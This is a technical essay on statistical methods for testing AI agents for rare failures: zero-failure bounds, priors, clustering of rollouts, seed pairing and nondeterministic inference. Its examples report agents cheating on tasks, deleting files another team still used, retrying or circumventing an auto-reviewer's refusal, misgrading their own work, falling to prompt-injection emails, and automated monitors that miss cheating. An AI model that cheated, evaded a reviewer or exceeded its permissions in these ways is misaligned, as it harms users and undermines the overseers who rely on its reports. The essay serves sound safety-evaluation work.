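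When failures are rare, small tests usually can't show which of two systems fails less often. Reichherzer and colleagues tested whether training a small language model on secure examples made it less likely to introduce a security flaw. The model had to complete a line of code that compares secret tokens, where an ordinary equality check would leak information through its timing. Two thousand rollouts of each version typically contained no failures, and establishing that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total.

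OpenAI's simulated coding tasks produced enough failures to compare GPT-6 Astra, which drew 34 severe flags, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which drew 73. If the two models were equally likely to draw a flag, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 10,000. Both models worked on the same tasks, and tasks on which both drew a flag don't help show which is better, so accounting for the overlap would only strengthen the result. The size of the improvement is less certain. The reported reduction is 53%, with a rough 95% interval of 30% to 69%.

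The evidence for GPT-6 Sol, a sibling model, is much weaker. It had 42 flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a 36% reduction, but the interval runs from 6% to 57%.

### The Bayesian alternative

Unlike a confidence bound, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that p is below the limit. It requires a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), because it is simple to update. After k failures in n rollouts, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k.

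The table compares three priors, two of which are standard attempts to express ignorance.

| Prior | Probability before testing that p is below 1 in 10,000 | 95% bound after n clean rollouts | Clean rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.01% | 3.0/n | 29,955 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.6% | 1.9/n | about 19,200 |
| Optimistic (a = 0.1, b = 1) | 40% | 0.58/n | about 5,800 |

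The uniform prior gives almost exactly the ordinary bound. The optimistic prior reduces the cost from $60,000 to under $12,000, but mostly because it starts with a 40% probability that the team is good enough. A test with no failures can't correct such a prior, because it doesn't show how far above zero p is. With ten failures, the choice of prior makes little difference, and the three bounds are 17.0/n, 16.3/n and 15.8/n.

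A prior can be based on evidence, such as tests without failures on last year's version of the team. The testers then have to judge how relevant a rollout of the old version is to the new one. If the new test also produces no failures, the bound on the failure rate may depend more on that judgement than on the new test. It seems sensible to report the uniform-prior bound alongside any bound based on another prior.

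Kaur avoids choosing a whole distribution by comparing just two rates. Suppose the database team fails in either 1 of 10,000 rollouts or 1 of 20,000. A test of 29,956 rollouts with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only about 4.5, because even at that rate, a test this long would often include a failure. A test with one failure would still multiply those odds by about 2.2, because the higher rate would produce about three failures on average.

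Kaur also requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. If approving the worse system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates were equally likely beforehand, approval requires odds of 100 to 1. Reaching those odds takes 92,097 clean rollouts and costs about $184,000, three times as much as the usual test.

### Can testing alone show an extreme rate?

Software engineers faced the same problem when aviation authorities wanted the most critical flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing the software as a black box. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the shortcut of testing redundant programs separately and multiplying their failure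 rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would take just as long.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year with a Bayesian argument. Start from a uniform prior and observe n clean runs. The probability that the next m runs are also clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this is about one half. A system that has survived a period of testing has roughly an even chance of surviving another period of the same length, and anyone who claims much more must have had good reasons before the test began. For the database team, 29,956 clean rollouts would give only a 2.9% chance of a year without a lost table. (The owner's limit doesn't demand such a year. It allows 100 lost tables, which is why testing can settle the matter here.)

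Kaur proves a version of this result for AI safety tests. If a model's suspected failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000, seeing no failures in 100,000 or fewer independent trials can't double the odds that the true rate is half the suspected rate rather than the suspected rate itself. Kaur argues that for dangers this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks, but doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare.

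The best-developed reply keeps the arithmetic but adds that other evidence. A proof or a thorough inspection can justify some probability that software has no relevant fault, and clean tests are then much stronger evidence of reliability. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with such a belief. Suppose the database engineers are 90% sure that a permission check blocks every deletion of a table without a backup. After 30,000 clean rollouts, the probability that the next rollout fails is at most about 1 in 760,000, whatever they assume about the failure rate if the check is flawed. If they are only 50% sure, it's at most about 1 in 108,000.

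This reply helps with the ordinary software around the language models, but not with the models themselves. At ordinary temperatures a model gives every token some probability, so nobody can plausibly claim that it will never write the wrong command. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that if a system fails only when both a complicated part and a simple part fail, its failure rate is at most the complicated part's rate times the probability that the simple part has any flaw, provided that doubts about the two parts are unrelated. If the agents attempt a bad deletion in at most 1 in 1,000 rollouts, and the check has a 1% chance of being flawed, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Confirming the first number takes 2,995 clean rollouts, or about $6,000. But the whole claim also depends on the 1%, which is an engineering judgement.

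The company could also estimate the failure rate from actual use. At about 2,740 runs a day, it would collect 30,000 in eleven days. A cautious owner could start with tables the company can do without, but a team whose failure rate is at the limit would destroy about three tables in that time.

The older argument also applies only to methods that rely on failures occurring on their own. Kaur acknowledges that the boundary would move if someone found a way to provoke failures using computation that grew more slowly than 1/p. Importance sampling and splitting are attempts to do that.

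### What published zeros allow

Developers often report that a model never failed a test. If they also report the number of trials, readers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 anti-scheming study by Schoen and colleagues, in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded its work in 2,800 rollouts. The 95% upper bound on its misgrading rate is 0.11%, or about 1 in 935, so a million runs could still include more than a thousand failures.

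The GPT-6 Astra system card reports several results of zero failures, along with the number of trials. Some come from tests of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra and often delegate work to subagents.

| What never happened | Trials | Highest rate still compatible (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| A severity-4 flag in simulated coding tasks | 54,218 | 1 in 18,100 |
| False data labels after a warning about the harm they would do | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
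| A successful attack on dots by a repeatedly refined email | 2,638 | 1 in 880 |
| Dots misled by false hints in notifications | 151 | 1 in 51 |
| Dots going wrong after an explicit change of permissions | 17 | 1 in 6 |

Only the first of these tests has enough trials to meet a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000. But each of its trials was the last turn of a task, not a whole rollout, and its bound applies only to what the monitor flagged.

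The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. In another test, OpenAI sent dots 500 emails in each of 100 rollouts. These included 16,600 attacks in total, none of which succeeded. The bound is 1 in 5,500 if each attack counts as a trial, but 1 in 34 if each rollout does. The 2,638 refined emails in the table likewise came from 100 chains, in which the attacker learned from each failed attempt. Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign like this is a single trial however many messages it contains, which again gives a bound of 1 in 34.

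The card's best-known result of zero failures comes from the auto-review test. In this test, a second model refuses to let the agent run a command, and the agent fails if it retries something similar or tries to get around the refusal. Astra failed in none of its rollouts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5%. The test's description doesn't include the number of rollouts, so we can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's failure rate from the zero alone.

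The number of rollouts can be guessed from a neighbouring figure. Sol went as far as exploiting a gap in the reviewer's configuration in 0.3% of cases, so it must have had at least 286 rollouts, because one case in fewer would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra had at least as many rollouts as Sol, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% or lower. Sol would then have failed roughly 14 or more times and Astra not at all. This strongly suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol on this test, but it is only weak evidence that Astra's failure rate is tiny.

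Some of the card's other percentages show that a rounded zero can be weak evidence that failures are rare. In simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases when it had no written policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% when it had one. The policy was meant to make the model more careful, so the difference is probably due to chance. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

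Missing counts are common. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune that the Astra card doesn't give the number of test items for its internal hallucination benchmark either.

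## When rollouts are not independent

The calculation that 29,956 clean rollouts put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 assumes that each rollout starts from its own scenario, drawn at random from normal use. Because preparing a new scenario takes more work than rerunning an old one, the database team's testers might prepare 300 scenarios and run each 100 times. That is also 30,000 rollouts for $60,000, but it can be a much weaker test.

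In the earlier example, one scenario in a thousand fails in 10% of its rollouts and the others never fail, so p is exactly at the owner's limit. A test of 30,000 different scenarios would miss the problem 5% of the time. A test of 300 scenarios has a 74% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, in which case it would find no failures.

The same problem appears on a smaller scale when rollouts share a scenario. A hundred rollouts of one randomly chosen scenario have about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, while one rollout of each of 100 scenarios has a 1% chance. Both tests produce 0.01 failures on average, but failures in the first test come in groups of about ten.

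### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios:

r = Var(p(s)) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, a tenth of the variance is between scenarios, so r is 0.1. It would be 0 if every scenario had the same failure rate, and 1 if each scenario either always failed or never did.

For rare failures, r is almost exactly the probability that a second rollout of the same scenario fails, given that the first one failed. The exact probability is p + r(1 − p).

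Now let m rollouts share a scenario. Each rollout has variance p(1 − p), and any two of them have covariance r × p(1 − p). Adding up the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances gives the variance of the number of failures:

m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The last factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of rollouts by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rollouts that would carry the same information.

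Suppose r is 0.02 for the database team. With 100 rollouts per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the 30,000 rollouts provide about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. If no rollout fails, the rule of three then gives an upper bound on p of about 3 in 10,000, which is three times the owner's limit.

This use of the design effect is approximate, because it corrects only the variance, which doesn't by itself determine the chance of a clean test. If the dangerous scenarios all fail 2% of the time and the rest never do, the exact bound is 2.3 in 10,000. If failure rates instead follow a beta distribution across scenarios, it is 1.8 in 10,000. So the approximation is somewhat too cautious here, if r is in fact 0.02.

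### The worst case

Some failures depend entirely on the scenario. For example, the backup tool might always skip tables with a certain kind of name, and the agents might always rely on its report. The failure would then occur in every rollout of a few scenarios and in no rollout of the others, so 99 of the 100 rollouts of each scenario would add no information.

In that case, 300 clean scenarios count as 300 trials. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1%, or 100 times the owner's limit. The scenarios must still be a random sample of normal use for this bound to be valid, but it holds for any value of r.

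The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate, in failures per 10,000 rollouts, after 30,000 rollouts with no failures. The third row uses all 2,000 jobs in the company's log.

| Scenarios × rollouts of each | r = 0.02 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1,000 | 21 | 300 | 950 |
| 300 × 100 | 3.0 | 31 | 99 |
| 2,000 × 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 30,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

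All four tests cost $60,000 in rollouts. Only the last one meets the owner's limit, and it does so whatever r is.

### What to do when r is unknown

A test without failures can't show how failures cluster. Every scenario has an observed failure rate of zero, so the variance between scenarios and the total variance are both zero, and the formula for r becomes 0/0.

If a failure occurs, the testers should run that scenario another 100 times, for $200. The share of reruns that fail is a direct estimate of r. The estimate is rough because the next dangerous scenario may fail much more or less often, so it helps to average over several failures.

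If the testers see no failures, they can look at near misses, such as delete commands that a permission check blocked. Suppose they find 300 near misses in the 30,000 rollouts, 30 in each of ten scenarios. The intraclass correlation of the near misses is then about 0.29.

Real failures may cluster less than near misses. If the check let through one bad command in a hundred at random, a dangerous scenario would fail in 0.3% of its rollouts, and r for real failures would be about 0.003. But if the check didn't cover a certain kind of table, every bad command in a scenario with that kind of table would get through, and failures could cluster about as strongly as near misses. So near misses are useful for estimating r only if the testers understand what separates them from failures.

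Measurements on other tasks can suggest a range for r. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. On the 165 questions from GAIA, which require reasoning and tool use, r was between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining information from several documents, r was between 0.50 and 0.74.

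Correlations this high make repeated runs much less informative. GPT-4o's score on the easiest GAIA questions comes from 3,392 runs on 53 questions, with an r of 0.56. The design effect is about 36, so those runs carry as much information as 93 independent ones. The researchers report an accuracy of 22.7%, plus or minus 8.7 percentage points. They also recommend a simple formula that treats all runs as independent, which would give a margin of only 1.4 points.

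Their estimates of r also depend on the number of repeats. On the same GAIA questions, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.65 with two runs per question and 0.56 with 64. It is higher with fewer runs because their formula counts some of the random variation within each question as a difference between questions. Testers with few repeats can correct for this by dividing the variance within scenarios by the number of repeats, m, and subtracting the result from the variance of the scenario averages.

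In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured a similar quantity for an agent's settings. They gave single agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, under 432 combinations of instructions, time limit and model. They ran each combination five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs. Among genuine attempts on three of the tasks, about 46% of the variance in scores was between combinations, and the rest was between repeats of the same combination. If a company's users can change the settings, five runs with one combination therefore give about as much information about the average combination as 1.8 runs with different ones.

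Neither study measured rare failures. Successes that depend on whether a question is within the model's ability may cluster much more than failures that require an unlucky token. But rarity alone doesn't guarantee a low r. The lowest value on GAIA came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where its accuracy was 6.6%, while Qwen3-235B had an r of 0.74 on a sample of questions where its accuracy was only 13%.

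Without better evidence about the correlation between rollouts of the same scenario, the database testers should probably report the bound for a range of values, such as 0.02 to 0.3, and for the worst case. With 300 scenarios and 100 rollouts each, the bound is 3 in 10,000 at 0.02, 31 in 10,000 at 0.3, and 100 in 10,000 in the worst case. If the owner can't accept that much uncertainty, the testers need to add scenarios.

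### Dividing the budget between scenarios and repeats

For a fixed number of rollouts, more scenarios with fewer repeats are always at least as good. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

(variance between scenarios) / (number of scenarios) + (variance within scenarios) / (number of rollouts)

Only the first term depends on how the testers divide the rollouts. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that spreading 400 runs over 100 questions instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. Their calculation assumes an r of about 0.83, which is higher than any value they measured, but the reduction is still 61% if r is 0.3.

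This rule treats scenarios as free. If preparing a scenario has its own cost, the best number of rollouts per scenario is

m = √( (cost of a scenario / cost of a rollout) × (1 − r)/r )

Suppose it costs $50 to turn a job into a test scenario with a realistic copy of the database. With rollouts at $2 each, the formula gives 35 rollouts per scenario if r is 0.02, and 8 if r is 0.3. At r = 0.02, three plans that would all meet the owner's limit with no failures compare as follows:

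| Rollouts per scenario | Scenarios | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | $1.56 million |
| 35 | about 1,440 | $173,000 |
| 100 | about 890 | $223,000 |

It's safer to err towards fewer repeats. If r turned out to be 0.3 instead, a clean test with 35 repeats would bound p at 6.7 in 10,000, compared with 10.3 in 10,000 for the more expensive test with 100.

New scenarios also have to differ in ways that affect whether the system fails. If testers make 100 scenarios by changing the table names in one job, but failures depend on the job's instructions, they have effectively tested one scenario 100 times. Once they have used every scenario they can get, they can reduce the variance further only by running more repeats.

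### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The number of scenarios matters a great deal for some widely reported safety results. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios.

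According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Faisal doesn't give the total number of runs. It can't be 25 × 5 = 125, because 1.1% of 125 isn't a whole number, so some scenarios must have more than one variant.

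An average of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats in about 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the test would have found one bad scenario in 25, which is compatible with a true share of bad scenarios anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. Astra's cheating rate over a larger population of such scenarios could then be anywhere between 0.02% and 4%, and running the same 25 scenarios more times would barely narrow that range.

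If a model never cheated in 25 scenarios, the upper bound on its cheating rate would still be 11% in the worst case. If cheating depended on the environment rather than the scenario, there would be only 11 independent trials, and the bound would be 24%.

The published uncertainty is also large. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

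The biggest differences between models are still convincing. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and even if the test amounted to only 25 independent trials, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. The difference between Astra and Sol is far too small to show which cheats less. Because Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios rather than drawing them from a usage log, a company can't multiply 0.8% by its own number of runs to predict how often its agents will cheat.

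### Other links between rollouts

Rollouts can share more than a scenario. Suppose the database testers build their 300 scenarios from 20 copies of real databases, and failures depend on a quirk in the copy. The test then has only 20 independent trials, and the worst-case bound rises from 1% to 14%. In the worst case, the bound depends on how many independent instances of whatever causes the failure the test includes.

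Rollouts can also be linked through memory if agents save notes between them. One rollout may leave a note that a certain backup can be trusted, and hundreds of later rollouts may rely on it. Testers can erase the memory before each rollout, but if the deployed agents keep theirs, this excludes failures that saved notes could cause in deployment. In that case, it is better to run many separate sequences of jobs, each starting with an empty memory, and treat each sequence as one cluster.

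Caching can make rollouts repeat each other. If the test software stores the backup tool's first response and returns it in every later rollout, the testers will never see how the agents handle a different one. If it stores the model's outputs too, all 100 rollouts in a test may be identical. Server problems can also link rollouts that run at the same time, by causing timeouts in all of them. Testers can spread the rollouts over several days and record the server, database copy and time for each to check whether near misses cluster.

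All the rollouts may also share a judge. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one automated monitor to label agents' trajectories for cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how often it missed cheating that people had identified, but it still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a judge doesn't recognise one kind of failure, it misses that kind in every rollout, so running more rollouts doesn't average the error out. The design effect can't correct for this either, because a test with one judge contains no information about how judges differ. The testers need a second check that works differently, such as the before-and-after comparison of the database.

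A test usually covers one version of each model. Thirty thousand rollouts without a failure bound the failure rate only for those versions, because a later version could behave dangerously in ways that the tested one does not. If a vendor replaces a model halfway through the test, the testers should report the results from the two halves separately.

### Using dependence to compare two systems

When testers compare two systems, they can create dependence on purpose. Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two systems with the same seed can draw the same random numbers. With n runs of each system, the variance of the difference between their average results is

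(Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(old, new)) / n

Independent runs have a covariance of zero. If seeds that help one system tend to help the other, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. Sharma ran the simulation twice from each of 22 seeds, once with a universal basic income and once without. The results of the paired runs had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured.

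When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired analysis gave this reduction a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052, while treating the runs as independent gave an interval that included zero. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, pairing made the estimate from the 44 runs as precise as one from about 930 independent runs.

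Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, with or without the basic income. Two teams of language models run with the same seed may share nothing that stable. Once their texts diverge, the same random numbers no longer select matching words, and on a commercial model server the same seed may not even reproduce the same run. Sharma also warns that pairing makes a comparison less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated.

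The possible gain is also smaller for rare failures. Suppose the database testers want to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which takes about 471,000 independent rollouts per system. Even in the best case, where the new team fails only with seeds that also made the old team fail, they would need about 157,000 rollouts per system.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for paired results, which uses only the pairs in which exactly one team fails. For example, the old team might fail alone in six pairs and the new team in none. If the teams were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time.

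Pairing scenarios is more dependable because it doesn't require control over the random numbers. Suppose a new reviewer halves the failure rate in every scenario, and the testers run each scenario 100 times. If r is 0.02 for the old team, giving both teams the same scenarios instead of separate ones halves the variance of the comparison.

The testers can go further by running the planner and the coder once, saving the state just before the reviewer's first message, and continuing from there with each reviewer. The two rollouts then share everything up to that point, though they can still differ by chance afterwards.

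## Nondeterministic inference and reproducibility

If the database team fails at exactly the owner's limit, the testers spend an average of $20,000 on rollouts for each lost table they observe. They would want to rerun the failed rollout to watch the failure happen and check whether a new prompt prevents it. On most model servers, they can't rely on the failure recurring, even at temperature 0, because identical requests can produce different outputs. This nondeterministic inference has little effect on a failure rate estimated by counting, but it can invalidate methods that need exact repetition or exact probabilities.

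### Why identical requests give different outputs

Inference can be nondeterministic partly because computers round most of a model's numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for language models, keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

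Small programs called kernels do these sums on graphics processors (GPUs), often splitting a long sum into pieces to work on in parallel. Servers handle many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how a kernel splits each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. If the batch holds one request, the kernel shares the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, there are enough sums to keep all the processors busy, so a single processor adds the four numbers one after another.

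Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes varying outputs to changes in the batch of requests a server processes together, rather than to the random order in which parallel processors finish, which is a common explanation. The kernels that generate text almost always combine partial results in a fixed order. A server that receives exactly the same batch twice returns exactly the same outputs, but each user controls only one request in the batch, and the rest depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

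The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores (logits). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between the two scores had moved by about 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could explain the flip. At temperature 0 the software then picks a different word, and all the text after it can change, including what the other agents write.

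### Hardware, experts and model updates

The order of the additions also depends on the hardware. Different GPUs run different kernels, and a model spread over four GPUs combines its partial results differently from one spread over two. Customers of a commercial service rarely know which machines will handle their requests.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that if an expert can process only a limited number of tokens at once, other people's requests can affect which experts a token reaches. This can change the computation by much more than a rounding error.

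Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a vendor may also put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help customers notice changes.

Faults in the serving software can be just as hard to spot. Karvonen and colleagues report that a bug at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks while it kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. They simulated a milder bug in which, for 1% of tokens, the server ignores the scores and picks evenly among the leading candidates. In the earlier example with three possible words, such a bug would make "dropped" about twelve times as likely at temperature 1, raising its probability from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 276.

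### How much outputs vary at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Nondeterministic inference can make an agent's scores vary about as much as deliberate randomness does. In the study of 60,000 coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B fixed between 19.8% and 25.2% of the bugs in ten runs at temperature 0 inside one framework, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been 1.9 points if each bug had independently had the average 22.3% chance of being fixed. In all six pairs of model and framework, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature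 0 as at the recommended temperature, although ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

Temperature 0 makes two runs diverge later. The median divergence point moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. If database rollouts behaved similarly, two of them would probably diverge within the planner's first turn of 250 tokens.

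Yuan and colleagues tested 12 setups that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the setups, all at temperature 0. The share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a similar standard deviation, 9.1 points. The result suggests that each setup in effect drew new answers, and it isn't evidence that some setups make the model better at maths. On another set of 500 problems, over 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

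*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of server load. Two models answered the same 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0, running on the serving software SGLang with its standard settings. Only the number of problems SGLang handled at once changed between runs.

| Model | Texts that changed with load | Final answers that changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
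|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

More than half of the first model's texts changed, but its accuracy changed by only 0.3 points because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

### What batch-invariant kernels fix and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to a prompt about Feynman. Standard software finished a test job in 26 seconds. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42. Much of the slowdown came from attention code that the developers hadn't yet optimised heavily, but a fixed order also prevents a kernel from using the fastest way to split each sum.

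Two widely used open-source serving systems have since adopted the idea. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It runs on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3, gpt-oss and some mixtures of experts. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists support for sampling above temperature 0 with its three most common attention backends. This sampling is reproducible because SGLang computes each request's random numbers from that request's own seed, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Repeating a prompt with the same seed therefore gives the same text, and changing the seed draws a new random sample.

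Estimates of the cost vary widely. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs under realistic traffic and found much bigger penalties:

| Serving system | Time per output token compared with standard settings |
|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
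| Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

Detent is faster because many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once the software stops switching between them, so it fixes only the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is used. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that standard kernels always split the sums in the same way. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels.

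Making even a few requests deterministic may slow down the others in the same batch. *LLM-42* describes a test in which one deterministic request cut a batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels.

All these guarantees hold only for one combination of model, hardware and software, and they require access to the server. If the database agents run on a model that testers reach through a vendor's service, such as Claude Fable 5.2, the testers can't install different kernels.

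### What the noise does to a failure count

Serving noise is one more random input to the system, so the definition of the failure rate can absorb it. Let b stand for the conditions on the server, such as the batch and the type of GPU, and let v(b) be the share of real requests that meet those conditions. Then

P(τ | s) = Σ_b v(b) P(τ | s, b)

If the test rollouts run under the same mixture of conditions as real use, the share that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p. Noise from nondeterministic inference doesn't make the estimate less precise either, because the variance of each outcome is still p(1 − p).

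Yuan and colleagues' data give little support for their argument that testers who sample in BF16 may need substantially more runs for the same confidence. With 64 random answers to each of the 30 maths problems, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, and the two reasoning models varied by only 0.4 and 0.9 points between setups in BF16. One of the other models didn't vary at all in FP32, probably because the setups shared seeds and FP32 let them reproduce the same answers. Reproducing the same answers makes results look steadier without adding information about the model.

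Small changes in a rare token's probability can be large in relative terms. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times in different batches and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved the most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. But the underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range. If noise raises the score of "dropped" by 0.1, its probability at temperature 1 rises from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 3,100, a relative increase of about 10%. Random increases and decreases of this size nearly cancel over many rollouts, so they barely affect p.

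A test can misstate the failure rate if it runs under different conditions from real use. Suppose the coder drops a table in 5 of every 10,000 rollouts when the server is busy and never when it is quiet, and a fifth of real use falls in busy periods. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but testers who run everything overnight, when the server is quiet, will see no failures. Testers also can't easily predict which conditions are worse. Fu and colleagues found more noise in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. It's safer to send test requests through the same service as real ones and at ordinary hours.

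Serving noise matters most at temperature 0, where it may be the model's only source of variation. Suppose a scenario fails only if the model takes a branch like "New York City", which appeared in 0.8% of answers. The scenario would fail 0.8% of the time in real use, but a test with batch-invariant kernels would give a failure rate of either 0% or 100%.

### Replaying a rare failure

Even with the same seed, a second run rarely matches the first for long. Karvonen and colleagues had a reference server check text generated by another server, using the same seed and the same preceding text for each token. More than 98% of the tokens matched. That is enough to detect a server secretly running a cheaper version of the model, but not enough to replay a run exactly. If each token matches independently with 98% probability, a run of 100 tokens repeats exactly only 13% of the time. A database rollout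 has about 30,000 output tokens. For a 95% chance of repeating all of them, mismatches would have to be rarer than 1 in 580,000 tokens.

The same mismatches undermine seed pairing.

Deterministic serving can make a model's outputs reproducible. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled answers to maths problems at temperature 1 on each of three models, and every answer matched exactly, even in different batches. But in SGLang's own deterministic mode, seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method, so testers should check replay under mixed traffic before relying on it.

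A multi-agent rollout also depends on things outside the model. If a tool's response contains the current time, the next prompt is different and so is everything after it. If two agents' messages arrive in the opposite order, a third agent reads a different context. To replay a rollout exactly, testers therefore need to feed back the recorded tool responses and deliver messages in their original order.

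The database testers can learn a lot without exact replay. Suppose the coder deletes the table at turn 90. The testers can restore the database and all the agents' messages to their state just before that turn, then run 100 continuations with fresh randomness. Each continuation has 31 turns and costs about 52 cents, for a total of about $52. If the coder deletes the table in 40 of them, the dangerous situation had already arisen by turn 89. If it never does, the deletion at turn 90 was probably bad luck. The testers could also run another 100 continuations with a new reviewer prompt to see whether it helps from that point, which a single exact replay can't show.

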